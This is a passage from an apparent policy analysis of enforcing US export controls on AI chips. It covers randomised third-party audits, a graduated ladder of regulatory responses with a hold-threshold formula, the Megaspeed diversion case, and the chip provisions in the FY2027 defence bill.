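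This would weaken the competition for clients that Aarne and Grunewald expect to produce cheaper and better methods. In Gujarat, however, competition produced cheap audits from which the regulator learned little. BIS could reward good work by giving more assignments to the firms whose results prove most accurate when checked.

Rechecking a fifth of 2,500 visits would take 500 more visits a year. With 25 officials abroad, BIS might manage 225 if it did no other AI chip inspections, so it would need more staff or a second group of auditors. BIS could also test auditors by asking an honest data centre to move some of its servers before a visit, to see whether the auditors report them missing. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought it impractical for pollution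 because the regulator would have to encourage plants to pollute more, but moving servers into another room for a day does no harm.

BIS would do best to adopt the whole package, because the experiment changed several things at once and can't show which mattered most. For example, the auditors' fee nearly doubled, and that alone may have improved their work.

Chip smugglers may also be harder to audit than textile plants. Random assignment stops a smuggler from choosing a lenient auditor, but a smuggler who expects to make $20 million from a diversion can afford to bribe whichever one arrives. Sending two auditors from different firms and rewarding whistleblowers would each make bribery riskier.

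BIS already requires independent laboratories to test H200s bound for China, but its definition of independence doesn't exclude laboratories that hope the exporter will hire them again. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, relevant expertise and no financial stake in the final recipient, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

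Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose who audited a plant. India's national environmental audit rules also provide for random assignment. They took effect in August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

### What auditors would see and pass on

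Auditors could make the dispute over trade secrets easier to settle, because they can examine confidential records and give the government only their findings. An auditor would need to see serial numbers, delivery records and rack maps, and sometimes a seller's customer files or a cloud company's bills. Avellar and Grunewald classify audits of customer checks as "not invasive", but Nvidia would probably disagree, since customer files contain some of the information it most wants to protect. A contract could forbid the auditor from sharing the files with competitors or using them for other work. India's rules also require auditors to keep information confidential and ban conflicts of interest, according to TaxTMI.

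BIS would need the files only if something was wrong. After a normal audit, it could receive the number of chips the auditor looked for, the number that were there and working, and the serial numbers of any that were missing. Auditors should send this report even when every chip is in place. With results from every random audit, BIS could estimate what share of all audited chips had disappeared and spot any auditor who never reported a problem.

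The seller should receive the serial numbers of missing chips too, so that it can't later claim it had no warning about the customer.

Using several audit firms would avoid putting every record in one database, although each firm would still be a target for Chinese intelligence. The Big Four have large businesses in China, which could make them reluctant to report a Chinese buyer. BIS could exclude them from such cases or use specialist firms with no Chinese clients.

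BIS would still have to act on the reports. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit that found officials weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. In Gujarat, about 30 percent of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit report, and many went unpunished. BIS could avoid that by automatically suspending a buyer's licence when a report is overdue, so the buyer couldn't receive more chips until the auditor had visited.

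## When should regulators step in?

Auditors, location checks and sellers' own screening produce warnings, most of which have innocent explanations. Someone has to decide how much evidence justifies stopping a sale. At present the seller usually decides, and the government steps in late or not at all.

### The case for a larger state role

A seller that cares only about money weighs its profit on a suspicious order against the fine it might pay, and ignores the harm the chips could do in China. If a diverted shipment helps the Chinese military train a better hacking model, the harm falls on the American public and US allies, while the seller keeps the profit. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties an externality, and it is the usual reason for a government to intervene.

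The government can also combine what different companies know. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Supermicro says it blocked the company from February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to it in June or October of that year (accounts differ). It isn't clear whether Supermicro told anyone else about its block, but BIS can warn every large seller at once.

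Secret intelligence matters most when a buyer hides who is paying. The December indictment alleges that the businessman Shuwei Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers. A server maker reading Megaspeed's corporate filings would probably not have found him, but an intelligence agency might have. If a warehouse in Malaysia stays shut, only another government can ask the Malaysian authorities to open it.

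These arguments concern what the state could do, but it did much less in the Megaspeed case. According to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026), BIS put the company on the Entity List only in November 2026. By then, 17 months had passed since BIS agents inspected the company, and the affair had become a national scandal.

### The case against

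The direct cost to taxpayers is a weak objection. The administration wants to give BIS another $215 million a year, about a quarter of the value of Megaspeed's chip imports in November 2025 alone. Lost sales are a more serious concern. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, raised this concern in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which urged lawmakers to keep measures that would harm the AI chip industry out of the annual defence bill.

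The losses could spread beyond China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, warns that stricter customer checks can make governments worry about espionage and prefer computing power they control themselves. The United States would then lose some of the leverage that makes the controls work.

BIS might also hold too many orders, because an official who lets a smuggler through may have to explain it to Congress, but one who delays a hundred honest start-ups probably won't. Banks respond to similar incentives by reporting too much.

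Political influence is another risk. If former officials are right that smuggling cases stalled inside Commerce in 2025, giving Commerce more power would also let its leaders stall more cases. This is a good reason to set written triggers for investigations in advance, so that an official who wants to skip an investigation has to explain why.

The last objection is that trying to stop server smuggling makes little sense when a Chinese company can rent the same chips in Johor. Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance". They also point out that renting and smuggling are substitutes. If the government restricts renting, some customers will turn to smugglers, and presumably the reverse is also true.

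Counting seized chips overstates what policing hardware alone will achieve, because buyers can rent chips instead of smuggling them. Pushing a buyer from smuggling to renting is still a partial success, because a rented chip is easier to control. A cloud company meters its customers' use for billing and can cut them off, whereas a chip smuggled to Shenzhen is out of reach for the rest of its working life.

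### Start with persuasion, then escalate

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only if a company doesn't respond, rather than choose between trusting companies and punishing them. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion as the wide base where most companies stay. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence.

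Companies listen to the advice at the bottom of the pyramid if they believe that ignoring it will lead to the harsher measures above. The regulator also has to return to milder measures when a company improves, or the company gains nothing by cooperating. Regulators need both persuasion and punishment, because always punishing loses the goodwill of honest companies and persuasion alone lets the others take advantage.

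Ayres and Braithwaite also explained why a single drastic penalty isn't enough. If the only penalty would destroy a company that everyone depends on, the company knows the regulator won't use it. An export ban on Nvidia looks very much like such a penalty. A 30-day hold on shipments to one Nvidia customer is a far more believable threat.

Their approach assumes that the regulator and the company will keep dealing with each other, which is true of Nvidia, Supermicro and Dell. But a shell company that plans to close next month has no reason to heed a warning, and may ship faster after getting one. BIS should therefore start with persuasion for established sellers and go straight to checks and holds for large, unknown buyers.

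To guard against regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see the regulator's information and take part in its negotiations. Most smuggling files are too sensitive to share with such groups, but an inspector general and senior members of Congress could play a similar role confidentially.

### A ladder for AI chips

The table adapts the pyramid to AI chips. The numbers in it are illustrative.

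| Step | What officials do | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Data request | Ask all the main sellers for a customer's serial numbers and delivery addresses | A red flag at a customer with more than 1,000 chips |
| End-use check | Visit the sites and test chips chosen at random | A seller blocks the customer, or the sellers' lists don't match the customer's inventory |
| Shipment hold | Tell every main seller to stop deliveries for 30 days | The customer obstructs an inspection, can't locate 1 percent of the sampled chips, or imports more after a seller's block |
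| Licence condition | Allow further sales only with location checks and outside audits | A hold ends without a clear answer, a seller fails to report a block, or a conflict of interest comes to light |
| Prosecution | Seek charges against the people responsible | Evidence of intent, such as false papers or dummy servers |
| Standing mandate | Require reports and checks for all large exports | Random checks across a country find 2 percent of chips missing, or several large sellers fail to report |

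BIS already has the legal power to take most of these steps, though an end-use check abroad needs the host government's consent. To hold a shipment, it can send the sellers is-informed letters and leave any licence application pending while it investigates. Unlike the other steps, a standing mandate applies to companies that have done nothing wrong, so it needs evidence that the system as a whole is failing, not just evidence of one bad customer.

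Each trigger is something an outsider could later verify, unlike "the customer seemed suspicious," which a seller and an official could argue about for months. For the same reason, the trigger for missing chips is a share of the sample rather than an absolute number.

A seller that fails to report a blocked customer should face closer oversight, whether or not the customer turns out to be a smuggler. Suppose sellers had five working days to tell BIS that they had blocked a customer, and missing the deadline led to an outside audit of their customer checks. Keeping a block quiet, which currently has no consequences for the seller, would then be risky.

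A conflict of interest doesn't prove wrongdoing, so it shouldn't lead to a penalty by itself, but it is a reason for someone else to do the checking. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia has told the Securities and Exchange Commission it is examining possible export violations. That examination would be more convincing if an auditor who answered to BIS did it.

Customers should also be able to move down, but one clean inspection should not be enough, because the Supermicro case allegedly involved dummies. Two random checks, with the chips switched on and their identity verified, would be safer.

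### How much suspicion justifies a hold?

A hold prevents harm if the buyer is a smuggler and wastes money if it isn't. Let *q* be the probability that an order is heading for diversion, *H* the harm if it gets through, and *C* the cost of the delay when the buyer is honest. Holding the order is worthwhile when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*,

which is the same as

*q* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

If *H* is $50 million and *C* is $2 million, the threshold is 2/52, or about 4 percent. It is this low because one smuggled order does as much harm as holding 25 honest ones. If one of 26 such orders comes from a smuggler, holding all 26 costs the honest buyers $50 million and prevents $50 million of harm.

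The delay cost is easier to estimate than the harm. A $50 million order buys about 1,100 of the newest chips. If each would rent for $3 an hour, a 25-day delay would lose $2 million in rent. The $50 million figure for the harm is just the price of the chips, used as a stand-in. Nobody has measured how much a diverted chip harms national security. Tang and Tran note that Washington hasn't settled whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or merely shape how it develops, and the size of *H* depends on the answer.

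| Situation | *H* | *C* | Act if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold of 25 days | $50 million | $2 million | 4% |
| The harm is a fifth as large | $10 million | $2 million | 17% |
| The harm is five times as large | $250 million | $2 million | 0.8% |
| The hold lasts five months | $50 million | $12 million | 19% |
| Officials ban the sale, at a cost of $35 million if the buyer is honest | $50 million | $35 million | 41% |

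The ladder has steps because a little suspicion can justify a short delay, but officials need much better evidence for a long delay or a ban, as the last two rows show. A hold should therefore expire after a month unless investigators have found more evidence.

The formula also assumes that a hold always stops a smuggler. If investigators detect the smuggling only half the time and release the chips otherwise, the benefit of a hold halves and the threshold rises to about 7 percent. Holds are harder to justify when investigators are slow or careless.

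If one buyer in fifty is a smuggler, an order with no warning signs has a *q* of 2 percent and should go ahead. To raise *q* above 4 percent, a warning sign has to be about twice as common among smugglers as among honest buyers. A sign that half of honest buyers show would barely meet that standard even if every smuggler showed it, so BIS shouldn't hold an order just because the customer is new to the market. An obstructed inspection is much stronger evidence. If it is ten times as common among smugglers, *q* rises to 17 percent, which is high enough to justify a short hold but far too low for a ban.

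Even at a 17 percent hit rate, five out of six held buyers would be honest, so BIS would have to work quickly and publish how many holds found no smuggling. It could also compensate honest buyers by giving their next licence application priority.

### Would the triggers have worked on Megaspeed?

The table applies the triggers to what officials, companies and prosecutors say happened. Megaspeed denies smuggling and is not a defendant.

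| Date | Event | Step triggered | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce's monitoring raises concerns | Data request | Asked for records late that year, and asked Nvidia for all its sales in May 2025 |
| February 2025 | Supermicro blocks Megaspeed, by its own account | End-use check | Inspected in June |
| October 2025 | Nvidia's staff can't open crates, and Nvidia blocks sales | Shipment hold | No known hold |
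| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports $787 million of Nvidia chips | Shipment hold, if none is in place | No blacklisting for another year |

The early steps happened, but slowly. An inspection in March 2025 would have come before the alleged Supermicro shipments of late April and May. Prosecutors say those shipments belonged to a scheme that partly served Megaspeed. Even then, an inspection might not have exposed the scheme, because Shao's companies allegedly hid who was behind the orders.

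A hold in October 2025 would have made the clearest difference. By then Megaspeed was under investigation and had not let a supplier finish an inspection, so *q* was surely above 4 percent. The hold would have caught the November shipment. If Megaspeed is as honest as it says, the same ratio of delay cost to value as before puts the cost of the delay at about $31 million, far less than the $787 million at stake.

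The October hold would have depended on a duty to report, because Nvidia didn't tell the government about its block. The conflict-of-interest trigger would have failed, because Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang became public only a year after the chips arrived.

The Justice Department's request that Commerce pause its inquiry could also have hindered BIS, but BIS can hold shipments while witness interviews are paused. There was little reason to let the shipments through for the sake of secrecy, because American agents had already questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in June.

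This test is flawed because anyone who writes triggers after reading about Megaspeed will write ones that catch it. BIS could run a fairer test by applying the triggers to a few hundred past customers, including many that turned out to be honest, and counting the false alarms.

### What Congress put in the defence bill

Congress is moving towards a standing mandate without waiting for the other steps. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on it that week, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

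| Bill | What it would do | In the text of 8 December? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require ways to verify that exported AI chips haven't gone to China | Yes |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review other licences | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export-control law to cloud computing | Not one of the bills reported as included, but the text has its own remote-access requirement |

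The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names the three export-control bills in the package: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Nvidia had helped to defeat an earlier measure, the Gain AI Act, in 2025, but Senator Tim Scott, whose approval the new package still needed, gave it shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

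### The Chip Security Act

The most detailed public criticism of the Chip Security Act is *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by the blogger Rehman (2026). Rehman admits having no legal experience but quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Lawmakers may have changed some details since then.

That version would give Commerce a year, rather than the 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Commerce could choose from about four options, including location checks based on signal timing and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". If foreign customers buy about 3 million Nvidia chips a year, another 1.5 million would be exported in the extra six months before the requirement began, although Nvidia could add some checks to those chips later through software.

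Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them, but it could decide not to require them because the wording changed from "shall" to "may". Rehman blames industry pressure for the change but offers no direct evidence.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random. A smuggler who knows the date can borrow servers or set out dummies. Commerce could fix this by choosing dates and serial numbers at random, which the quoted text doesn't prevent. But Commerce could also accept a yearly inventory that the customer fills in, which would be nearly useless because a smuggler can list chips that are no longer there.

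The reporting rule may be the most valuable part. Within a year, Commerce would have to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination, after reasonable time to fix a fault. Evidence of tampering would also require a report. A seller could no longer avoid reporting by never forming a suspicion, because a failed check would be enough. The provision sets no deadline for BIS to act on a report. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, so inspectors might not have a list to check against.

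Nvidia has meanwhile gone further on its own. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Responsive regulation would predict such a change from a company that could see a mandate coming. The requirement is a real improvement, but Nvidia can drop it once the pressure fades, which it couldn't do with a law.

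### The AI Overwatch Act

WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks had added his AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's defence bill. The Act's 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales would mostly turn current policy into law, since BIS already presumes it will refuse licences for those chips. The ban would not detect smuggled chips, but it would keep the evidence simple, because investigators who found a Blackwell chip in China would know that nobody had licensed the sale.

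For other advanced chips, Congress would get 30 days to block a licence, Faisal reports. This partly addresses the worry about political influence, because a Commerce secretary could no longer approve a controversial sale alone. But companies can lobby Congress too. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill. Licence reviews also miss smugglers, because they don't apply for licences.

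### Remote access

The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over cloud computing. News reports don't list it among the bills in the defence package. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the package would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

BIS's rule of November 2026 already covers large data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted pointed out that overseas sites are easier to regulate because BIS can attach conditions to the export of the chips. When a Chinese company rents chips inside the United States, nothing crosses a border, so BIS needs a firmer legal basis. How much the defence bill adds will therefore depend on whether its requirement applies to American data centres.

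A developer can also easily evade a licence limit by renting chips from several companies. BIS set its limit at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A Chinese developer that rented 700 from each of ten unrelated companies would have 7,000, without any of the ten needing a licence. Some of Tang and Tran's experts thought regulators might have to set thresholds ten times lower to catch this. At 76 H100s, or about ten servers, the limit would start to affect university laboratories and small companies. Cloud providers would also have to compare customers' identities, payments and usage to find those acting together. Other experts thought a well-chosen threshold could stay narrow, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than ordinary research.
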